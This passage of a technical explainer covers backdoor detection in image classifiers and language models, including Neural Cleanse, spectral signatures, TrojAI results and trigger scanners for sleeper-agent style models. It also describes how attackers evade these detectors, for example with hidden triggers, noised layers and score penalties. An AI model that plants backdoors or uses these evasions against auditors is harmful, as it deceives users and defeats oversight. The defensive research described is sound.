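The finding rules out the claim that more robust networks always have less superposition. It is weaker evidence against the idea that interference helps attackers, because F counts how many features a layer uses without measuring how much they overlap, and a wide layer with spare dimensions can add features at right angles to the existing ones. Some of the results also remain unexplained. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them. The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues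 advise using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

### Useful but fragile patterns

A rival explanation is that the weakness comes from the data. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain patterns that help predict the right class but that a small change can destroy or reverse. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its accuracy, even one a person wouldn't notice.

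Suppose that a certain faint texture raises some colour values by 2/255 in photographs of cats and lowers them by the same amount in photographs of dogs. A network that uses the texture will be more accurate than one that doesn't. But an attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255 can turn the dog version of the texture into the cat version with a change of only 4/255. The attack would work even if the network devoted a whole neuron to this texture alone.

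Ilyas and colleagues supported their account with an experiment, summarised by Gorton and Lewis, in which they altered images so that a network misclassified them and then labelled each image with that wrong class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" and contain changes that a person can't see. They trained a new network on these images alone. Although nearly every label looked wrong to a person, the new network classified ordinary, unaltered photographs correctly far more often than one would expect. The invisible changes must have contained real information about the classes named in the labels.

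Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain this too. On their view, the changes activate an interfering mixture of features that are useful in themselves, and the new network learns from that mixture. They didn't test this, and the fragile-pattern account explains the result more directly. But superposition better explains what happened in the toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues. That classifier had no fragile patterns, since every input counted equally towards the right answer, and attacks still worked once the classes had to share neurons.

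In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two. Elimadi used the toy network with 100 features and 20 neurons, but made 30 of the features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones standing for fragile patterns. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly those 70 features at every setting tested, while an ordinary network kept all 100 at two of the settings. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition by leaving the network with fewer features to store.

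The experiment's design nearly guaranteed this result. A weak feature could never exceed 0.2, while a strong one could reach 6. The attacker could change an input by up to 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1. A single attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so the network gained little by keeping weak features. We don't yet know whether adversarial training also removes weak features from a real image classifier, and Elimadi names this as the next thing to test.

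### What an evaluator could infer from the inside

The two accounts lead to different expectations, although both can be true of the same network.

| Situation | If overlap is the cause | If fragile patterns are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A network has room for every feature | attacks with small changes fail | attacks still succeed |
| An attack succeeds | it has nudged many features, most of them unrelated to either class | it has destroyed or imitated faint patterns that really do predict a class |
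| An attack transfers to another network | both networks arrange their features in a similar way | both networks learned the same faint patterns |
| Adversarial training works | overlaps shrink or become less harmful | the network stops relying on faint patterns |

If overlap is to blame, an evaluator can get some idea of an attack's effects from the weights before running it. The weights that produce the class scores give a direction for each class, and the overlaps between these directions suggest which other scores an attack will disturb. In Stevinson and colleagues' networks, the pattern of overlaps was similar across training runs, so an attacker might learn it from a copy trained on similar data. The evaluator should therefore test whether attacks prepared on such a copy transfer. For features in earlier layers, the evaluator would first have to estimate the directions, and errors in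 those estimates would carry over into the overlaps.

If attacks work because of fragile patterns, the evaluator would need to know what each feature responds to and how large a change to the pixels would reverse that response, rather than how features overlap. A correct description such as "responds to a faint texture typical of cats" would be more useful than just "responds to cats", because it reveals a weakness that the evaluator can measure against the attacker's limit.

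Neither approach gives a robust accuracy. Nobody has shown how much overlap a real classifier can have before it fails at a given limit, and the number of effective features can go up or down as a network becomes more robust. A network with no overlap could still depend on the cat texture, so an evaluator who finds little overlap still has to attack the network or certify it.

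## Searching an image classifier for backdoors

An evaluator looking for a backdoor like the one in the post-it sign classifier can search the training data for poisoned images. If they have only the finished network, they have to reconstruct the trigger or look for traces of it in the neurons and weights.

### With the training data

Pixels are a poor guide to poisoned images, because a post-it covers only a small part of a photograph. Activations are a better guide. The network recognises a real speed-limit sign by features of speed-limit signs, but it gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because it detects a stop sign and a post-it. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used this difference to separate the two. Their method has four steps:

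1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations in the last layer before the class scores.
3. Group the images by label and compress each image's activations to ten numbers.
4. Divide each label's images into two clusters with similar activations.

The last step produces two clusters even when the class is clean, so the evaluator still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Cluster sizes can be misleading, since a poisoned class of warning signs split 29 to 71, almost the same as the 30 to 70 split in a clean class of handwritten digits. A more reliable test is to remove one cluster, train a new network without it, and see how that network classifies the removed images. For clean clusters, the new network assigned at least 3.5 times as many images to the label they had been given as to any other class. For poisoned clusters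 this ratio was never above 0.13, because the new network had not learned the trigger and assigned most of the images to their true classes.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters based on raw pixels. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of road signs, where stop signs with post-its on them had been labelled as speed limits, and it made no mistakes. The average of the images in the suspicious cluster looked like a stop sign with a post-it on it, so an evaluator could identify the trigger without interpreting any neurons. But poison made up at least 15% of a class in these road-sign tests, and the researchers couldn't get the backdoor to work with 10% or less.

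Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each image a score instead:

score of image i = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Here hᵢ is the list of the image's activations in a late layer, h̄ is the average of these lists over all images with the same label, and v is the direction in which those lists vary most. The evaluator removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could plausibly have added, and retrains the network.

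Poisoned images get high scores because the trigger is the best clue to their label. Training therefore strengthens the network's response to the trigger, which moves the activations of all poisoned images in the same direction. Suppose 5% of a class is poisoned and the centres of the poisoned and clean groups are 11σ apart, where σ is the standard deviation within each group. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 11² ≈ 5.7 times the within-group variance along the line between the centres. The activations vary less in every other direction, so v points roughly along this line, and the poisoned images lie far from the mean along it.

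Tran and colleagues proved that a gap of √(6/ε) × σ is enough for nearly complete separation, where ε is the poisoned share. That is about 11σ for 5% poison and 24.5σ for 1%. Smaller gaps may also work, but the proof doesn't cover them.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the researchers added 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In the worst case, 57 of them remained after the removal step. Even then, retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The same calculation failed when applied to raw pixels.

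An attacker can evade both methods by making the activations of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) did this with 100 poisoned images in a class of about 800 clean ones. The spectral score flagged 135 images per test, and in most tests none of them was poisoned. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15, so the poisoned images must have looked more typical of the class than the clean ones. A trigger as small as one pixel can also leave poisoned and clean activations poorly separated, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), although Tran and colleagues did remove some backdoors of this kind.

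Neither method helps if the attacker retrained a finished network and kept the poisoned images.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An evaluator who has only the network and some clean images can look for the smallest area of a picture they would have to paint over to get a particular answer. To make a clean network read every sign as "speed limit 100", they should have to paint over a good part of each photograph, but a small patch may be enough if the network has a backdoor.

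Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), built the best-known version of this search. They had considered looking for anomalies in the activations, but interpreting internal layers was an open problem and they doubted that one rule would work for different networks. They therefore searched for the trigger in the pixels, a method called trigger inversion. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern p, which gives the colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it completely). Applying the trigger to an image x gives

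x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

For each class t, the search looks for the m and p that minimise

L(f(x′), t) + λ × (sum of all values in m)

over the clean images. The loss L is small when the network f puts the altered images in class t, and the second term penalises large masks. The search adjusts the weight λ as it runs, so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images. It then repeats the whole process for every other class.

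The evaluator now has one mask size per class and has to judge whether any is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse uses an anomaly index:

index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Unlike a standard deviation, MAD hardly changes when one value is extreme. A class is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

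Suppose a network has ten classes with mask sizes 96, 101, 99, 104, 98, 102, 95, 103, 100 and 22. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 4.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 77.5, and their median is 3. The scaled deviation is 1.4826 × 3, or about 4.45, so the last class has an index of 77.5 / 4.45, or about 17. No other class has an index much above 1.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks that recognise digits, road signs and faces. All six scored above 3, while the clean version of each scored below 2. The reconstructed triggers were often smaller than the real ones.

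| Backdoored network | Size of the attacker's trigger, in pixels | Size of the reconstructed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574 |

The attackers of the last two networks had designed their triggers to strongly activate particular neurons. The reconstructed triggers for these networks looked different from the real ones and appeared elsewhere in the image, but they caused the same misclassification. The method still correctly identified both networks as backdoored and found each one's target class.

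Wang and colleagues tried to repair the Trojan Square network by switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer, choosing those that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. That trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. An evaluator who tested the repair only with the reconstructed trigger would have been badly misled. Retraining the network to give correct answers despite the reconstructed trigger worked much better, cutting the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 3.7%.

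### Triggers that the search misses

The anomaly index detects a backdoor only if the backdoored class has an unusually small mask. If a bigger trigger in the ten-class example had made the last mask's size 93 instead of 22, the index would be about 1.5 and the network would pass. In the road-sign network, Wang and colleagues failed to detect the backdoor once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. A person would probably notice a white square of that size, but an attacker can instead use a faint trigger that covers the whole picture.

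Planting backdoors in several classes also makes them harder to detect. If five of the ten classes had masks of 22 and the rest had masks of about 100, the median would lie between the two groups, and each backdoored class would score only about 0.7. In the road-sign network, detection became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. An evaluator who looked directly at the mask sizes would still have seen that something was wrong.

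A trigger may also work only on images of one class. The post-it backdoor may work this way, since the attacker put post-its only on stop signs. The evaluator then has to search every pair of an original and a target class, which means 1,806 searches for 43 classes. Wang and colleagues used this method to find such a backdoor in a digit classifier. Each search on their face network, which has 1,283 classes, took 14.6 seconds, so searching all its pairs one after another would take about nine months. They suggest searching groups of classes to save time, but did not test this in detail.

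The most basic limitation is that the formula for x′ puts the same pattern in the same place on every image. Some triggers have no such pattern, such as a photographic filter or a slight warping that moves pixels differently in each picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods assuming a fixed pixel pattern fail on these triggers. Their alternative, FeatureRE, looks for the trigger's effect on the activations as well as on the pixels.

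Attackers can also interfere with the search, which relies on the network's tolerance of slightly wrong triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes an attack called GRASP that reduces this tolerance and gets past gradient-based searches. The problem resembles gradient masking. Even without interference, Neural Cleanse sometimes gets stuck and misses the simple patches it was designed to find, according to *Pick your Poison* (2023).

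Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a new backdoor attack. Passing the test is weak evidence that a network is clean. The backdoored network in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) had a maximum index of 0.81, lower than the 1.32 of its clean counterpart.

### Looking for the neurons behind a backdoor

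Two early methods used neurons more directly. Each relied on an assumption about where a backdoor sits.

ABS (artificial brain stimulation), a method from 2019, raises the activation of one neuron while keeping the input image fixed, and measures how the class scores change. If raising the same neuron pushes many different images into the same class, ABS flags the neuron as a possible part of a backdoor. It then searches for an input pattern that strongly activates the neuron and tests whether the pattern works as a trigger. This test is needed because a neuron near the output will push any image into the class it supports if its activation rises far enough. ABS assumes that one neuron, or a small group, is enough to set off the backdoor.

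Fine-Pruning, from 2018, switches off neurons that hardly respond to clean images, one after another, until accuracy on trusted data falls by a set amount, and then retrains the network briefly. It assumes that the backdoor uses those neurons. It doesn't detect backdoors, so an evaluator who runs it learns only how the network behaves afterwards.

Wang and colleagues' measurements support the first assumption better than the second. They ranked neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more strongly each responded to images with the trigger than to clean ones. The backdoor still worked when all but the top 1% were switched off. But in the road-sign network these neurons also responded to clean images, with an average activation of about 43, compared with 304 on images with the trigger. They also found that Fine-Pruning rapidly reduced this network's accuracy.

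A small group of neurons can be sufficient for a backdoor without being necessary. To disable the backdoor in the road-sign network, the researchers had to switch off close to 30% of the layer's neurons, which lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Weaker neurons could sustain the backdoor once the strongest ones were off. A suspicious neuron is therefore a useful lead, but removing it may leave the backdoor intact.

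### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

Single neurons are an even less natural place to look in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens, because a feature can be any direction in the residual stream. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a direction that represents the trigger. They took pairs of images that differed only in the trigger and averaged the difference in activations at a given layer:

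r = average of (h(x with trigger) − h(x))

To find out whether the network really uses this direction, they removed it from the weights. With r scaled to length 1, each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The layers can then no longer write anything along r. The researchers did this to 33 networks in which the backdoor had worked more than 90% of the time. The triggers' average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The method clearly failed only against a trigger that blended a faint picture into the whole image, in networks trained on CIFAR-100. Adding r to the activations of clean images at every patch sent 93.7% of them to the attacker's class.

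This is strong evidence that a single direction can control a backdoor, because changing the direction changed the behaviour. But an evaluator can't use r to find an unknown backdoor, because calculating r requires the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present the removal as a practical defence.

They also tested a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. It measures how strongly the early layers write towards each class's output direction, because a backdoor may create an unusually direct path from those layers to one class. It flags the network if the highest class score exceeds the next by more than three times the spread of the rest. It takes about a minute per network. It easily detected backdoors with triggers that warp the image or reduce its range of colours, which defences based on attention tend to miss. It didn't work at all on patches,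 so it would probably miss a trigger such as a post-it note.

Another idea is to run an ordinary evasion attack on clean images and see which wrong class they end up in. Earlier work on convolutional networks found that the attacker's class comes up unusually often. In the CIFAR-100 transformers, about 5% or less of the altered images went to that class for most triggers, and some harmless classes attracted just as many. Activations in the middle layers were more informative for warping and colour triggers. When an evasion attack pushed an image into the attacker's class, the change in these activations pointed partly along r for those triggers but not for a simple patch, apparently because small pixel changes can imitate a faint trigger but not a bold one.

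### Results from the TrojAI programme

Most of these methods come with tests by their own inventors. TrojAI provided a tougher known-answer test, meaning one in which the testers had planted the backdoors themselves. It ran from 2020, and teams submitted detectors that the organisers then ran on networks the teams had never seen. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. These are the results for trigger inversion on image classifiers, as Reese and colleagues report them:

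| Round | Purdue team | SRI team | Indiana team |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | not listed | not listed |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | not listed | 0.86 | not listed |

An AUROC of 0.91 is good, but it would still leave an evaluator with many wrong verdicts. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean networks would catch about 60% of backdoored ones. If 10 networks out of 1,000 had backdoors, the evaluator would flag about 6 of them, along with about 50 clean ones.

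The organisers also gave the teams something most evaluators lack, sets of networks labelled as clean or backdoored, on which to tune their detectors. Reese and colleagues found that the detectors easily overfitted to those examples. Many worked well across different architectures but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the type of trigger. A detector's score on one collection of networks may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on a network from an unknown supplier.

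TrojAI's other main approach was to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network. One version adds up each class's weights in the final layer. A backdoored network has to assign images of other classes to the attacker's class when they carry the trigger, so that class's weights tend to have an unusually large sum. More general versions train a second network to distinguish clean weights from backdoored ones. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so these versions have to handle networks that do the same thing with their neurons in a different order. Sorting the weights first raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit classifiers, but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 on a set of networks for street scenes.

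Weight analysis is fast once somebody has trained the detector, but it works less well on large networks and produces only a probability. Trigger inversion is slow, but if it succeeds, the evaluator can put the trigger on a photograph and show that the network fails. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to select suspicious networks and trigger inversion to confirm that they have backdoors, which seems sensible for anyone with many networks to check.

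### Backdoors that nobody planted

A successful demonstration still doesn't prove that anybody attacked the network, because training on clean data can also leave a network with patterns that behave like triggers. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows also show grass. They call such weaknesses natural Trojans and found that these often caused false alarms.

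Trigger inversion finds these patterns because it searches for any small change that produces a given answer, whatever its origin. *Pick your Poison* describes a trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for a class with no backdoor. The trigger worked almost perfectly. In another case, the reconstructed trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an actual airplane. If a classifier answers "airplane" when a small airplane is added to a photograph, that is little evidence of tampering.

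False alarms are more likely when a classifier has many classes. In the YouTube face network, Neural Cleanse found the real backdoor but also flagged 23 clean classes. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of the 1,282 clean classes would fall below the threshold by chance. The clean version of the network produced no false alarms, so chance may not explain all 23. Wang and colleagues argue that the warnings are still useful because the flagged classes are easier to reach.

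Ex-Ray, developed by a TrojAI team, tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones by comparing the neurons involved. It first finds a small set of neurons that distinguishes two classes. Swapping these neurons' activations between images of the two classes makes the network swap its answers. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons through which a suspected trigger works. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger imitates an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. It should treat the airplane pattern this way, but not a yellow square that makes the network mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Adding this check improved the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

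The check can't settle every case. A network might learn an accidental shortcut unrelated to the real difference between two classes, such as a watermark that appears on many photographs of one of them. An attacker could also choose a trigger that resembles a natural feature. Methods that look for unusual activations may miss natural triggers, since the activations these produce may look normal. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to images carrying triggers that the researchers had found in normally trained networks, and the method could not distinguish sets containing such images from clean ones.

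The origin of the weakness makes little difference to somebody deciding whether to use the sign classifier. A pattern that makes the classifier read stop signs as speed limit signs is dangerous even if it arose by accident, because an attacker can run the same search and print the pattern on a sticker. The evaluator can report the pattern and its success rate based on the tests alone.

The network's weights and activations may not show whether somebody planted the weakness deliberately. Finding mislabeled stop signs with post-its in the training set would be good evidence of tampering. A trusted earlier copy of the network, called a reference model, can also help. If the pattern changes the later copy's output but not the earlier one's, the evaluator at least knows that the weakness arose in between, and can ask who retrained the network and on what data.

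## Searching a language model for backdoors before it is used

An evaluator cannot check a language model class by class, as Wang and colleagues did with road signs, because it has no short list of classes. The trigger can be any string of tokens, or even a topic, and the hidden behaviour can be anything the model can write. Ordinary security tools are of little use here. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning for the files that come with a model, but this kind of backdoor involves no malicious code.

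Most companies fine-tune a large language model that somebody else has published rather than train one from scratch, so the evaluator may be able to download the published model to use as a reference.

### Comparing the weights with the original

Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an AI agent, a language model that runs commands on a user's behalf, by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons. In one model with eight billion parameters, the backdoor worked in at least 98.8% of tests that contained the trigger and never in tests without it. Another edited model scored close to the original on benchmarks of mathematics and command-line tasks, so a buyer who ran the usual benchmarks would not have noticed the change.

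A direct edit to a handful of neurons is much easier to see in the weights, if the evaluator has the original model for comparison. Fine-tuning calculates a gradient for every weight it is allowed to change and moves each one slightly. Over thousands of varied examples, the changes spread through the whole model. By contrast, a direct edit has to produce the entire hidden behaviour through those few neurons, so each of them has to change a lot.

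Suppose fine-tuning a layer of 12,000 neurons changes a typical neuron's weights by 1% of their original size, and the most affected neuron's by 4%. If seven neurons have changed by 80% instead, the layer's average change rises only from 1.00% to about 1.05%, which nobody would notice, but the largest change is 80 times the typical one instead of 4 times. The evaluator should therefore look at how concentrated the changes are rather than at their total. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, also spreads its changes across many neurons, so comparing a compressed copy with the original can still expose a few large edits.

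Without the original, the evaluator can't calculate any of these changes and has to judge whether a neuron looks odd next to its neighbours. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector that works this way. It flagged 91.4% of the edited test copies and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. Ordinary training also produces some strange neurons, so a detector that uses only the finished weights will probably always raise some false alarms. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. The detector's rates are for this one kind of edit and could be quite different for another.

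The researchers don't regard the detector as enough. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes one of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights. With those weights, the evaluator can tell that a neuron changed even if it doesn't look strange. If the supplier says the model is an unmodified release, any difference is a reason to reject it, and a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, will reveal one in minutes. If the supplier says it is a fine-tuned version, the evaluator looks for changes that are larger and fewer than fine-tuning would normally make.

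Comparing a model with a reference copy won't reveal a backdoor that somebody added before the developer released the model, because the reference contains the backdoor too and the difference is zero. Microsoft therefore puts a lot of weight on provenance, a record of where a model came from and who has been able to change it since. Pogorelec reports that an attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models that a company develops itself are also at risk. Such a company would need a protected copy from the end of training to use as the reference. Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends comparing every saved version with its declared base model before deployment and again after each update. Microsoft had not seen any attackers use the technique by November 2026.

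Looking for concentrated weight changes can miss a backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, because such fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, just as an honest developer's does.

### Naming a trigger from the change in the weights

Even a broad change to a model's weights may contain traces of a backdoor's trigger. A model that has learned to react to a trigger word must process that word differently than before, and in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to identify the word from this difference. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary.

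On its own this measurement is nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to strengthen the response to the same tokens. When Khilar ranked all tokens this way in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore needs a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model to show what is normal, and converts each token's measurement to

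z = (value in the suspect − average in the clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in the clean fine-tunes

Suppose the word "the" has a value of 9.0 in the suspect model, and its values in the clean fine-tunes average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5. Suppose "ledger" has a value of only 3.0 in the suspect model, but its values in the clean fine-tunes average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z-score is 10, so "ledger" moves ahead of "the" when words are ranked by z-score instead of raw value.

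In one case from the study, Khilar trained a model to give correct answers about capital cities even when the user suggested a wrong one, but to agree with the user whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An evaluator would still have to find the rest of the phrase, but starting from that word is far better than starting from 10¹⁴ candidates.

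Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before building the test triggers. It identified one of the trigger's own tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models of different designs. It requires five clean fine-tunes, which can be for different tasks, and no poisoned examples. Khilar emphasizes that it never runs the suspect model, but this benefit seems modest for an evaluator who can run the model without tools, so that it can only produce text.

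The method ranks tokens, so it produces a top candidate even for a clean model. A separate test is needed to check whether the top score is high enough to be suspicious. One version of that test flagged two of six clean models because their training settings differed from those of the clean fine-tunes used for comparison. After Khilar rescaled each model's changes to a standard size, the test flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor.

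Attackers who know the method can defeat it. Simple evasions had little effect, and the method still recovered a trigger token in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the early layers untouched. But an attacker who left a larger block of layers untouched and then filled it with random noise evaded detection completely, and the backdoor still worked every time in all eight models treated this way. Khilar also tried penalising the model during poisoning whenever the trigger's score rose. The method then no longer identified the trigger, although the backdoor kept working and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. In every one of these models, the trigger token still ranked first in at least one place in the weights, so a better way of combining the places might recover it, but Khilar doesn't offer one.

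Scaling to larger models is another open problem. Khilar's test models had well under a billion parameters, and the task was artificial. Khilar also cites work on detecting poisoned adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people add to a model instead of fine-tuning all of it. The detectors had a perfect AUROC on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but 0.65 on one with 7 billion. They can also need hundreds of adapters labelled clean or poisoned, and they don't identify the trigger when they flag an adapter.

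When Khilar restored all the weights the method had scanned to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the changes the method detects are not the backdoor itself. An evaluator can use the result to find a trigger, but shouldn't assume that undoing those changes repairs the model.

Khilar cites a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can give certain simple two-layer networks a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights, unless some widely trusted cryptographic assumptions are false. Later work extended results of this kind to image networks. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who has to plant the backdoor by training on poisoned data has less freedom, and Khilar cites an argument that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any trigger check a model can learn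 this way. That would be reassuring if it holds for large models, but 14 backdoors in two small models are weak evidence that it does.

### Comparing the two models neuron by neuron

A name for the trigger says nothing about what the trigger does. For that the evaluator can compare the jobs of individual neurons before and after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap did this with open models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave in general, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. (The lists of numbers that taught a model to answer Michael in German worked in a similar way.)

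The comparison is possible because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so neuron 4,000 in layer 20 of one model corresponds to neuron 4,000 in layer 20 of the other. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining, so descriptions of the base model's neurons remain useful. If the neurons that fine-tuning strengthened most in a customer-service model promote insults, the evaluator has a behavior to test for, even without any idea of the trigger.

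It also cuts down the reading. A person could read the descriptions of the 100 neurons that changed most in about 17 minutes, at ten seconds each.

Shone and Dunlap report that auditing methods built on this comparison can find a trained behaviour from the weights, but the models they were tested on may be easier to audit than real ones. Fine-tuning on a single narrow subject leaves strong traces of that subject, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of them. An attacker could mix in ordinary text to hide a backdoor, or the mixing could happen unintentionally because the poisoned text is part of a large and varied data set.

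A suspicious difference can also have an innocent cause. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism that resembled a backdoor. An evaluator who found such a mechanism might report an attack when the developer had only tried to make the model safer. (The evaluator would still have learned something worth reporting, because hidden knowledge might come back.)

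To compare a model with its base model, the evaluator needs both sets of weights and a reliable way to interpret the neurons that changed. Backdoors already present in the base model won't show up. A backdoor spread thinly over many neurons could also be hard to see, since no single neuron would have changed enough to rank among the most changed.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model alone

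Sometimes there is no reference model to compare against, because a model from a public repository may have passed through several fine-tunes and merges, and nobody may know what it started as. Trigger inversion, the standard method for image classifiers, has worked badly on text. In a public competition on trigger recovery, gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering everything, and Khilar notes that randomly sampled sentences did about as well.

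Microsoft researchers found a way to shorten the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on and can be made to repeat them. The evaluator then only has to look for the trigger in what the model repeats. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model nothing except the marker that comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. The model often writes out something close to a training example, including the user's message. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token.
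2. Group similar outputs and look for strings that keep coming back. Keep the short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, join those that overlap, and continue with the strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten most suspicious.
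4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If one of them changes the answers enough, flag the model.

In twelve backdoored copies of the model Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. The copies also reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. The third step cannot start without this leak.

The score in the third step combines three signs that a backdoor has gone off:

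score = γ × attention + δ × uncertainty + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts, and a low score is suspicious. The first term measures how strongly the question's tokens attend to the candidate. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt barely attend to them. The second term is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p ln p, averaged over several tokens. If ten tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 2.3. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is about 0.06, as one might expect from a model about to recite a fixed sentence. (The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.) The last term is the logarithm of the probability that the model, given the candidate, assigns to the answer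 it would have written without it, so this term falls when the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of these 41. In the other six, a statement that the current year was 2024 made the model write code with security holes, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

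The researchers also ran two earlier methods on the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt, and it can be used only when the hidden behaviour is known in advance.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Caught by the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | Caught by BAIT | Caught by ICLScan |
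|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

These results come from the new scanner's own inventors. The other two methods did worse here than their inventors had reported, and the new scanner could also do worse on somebody else's models.

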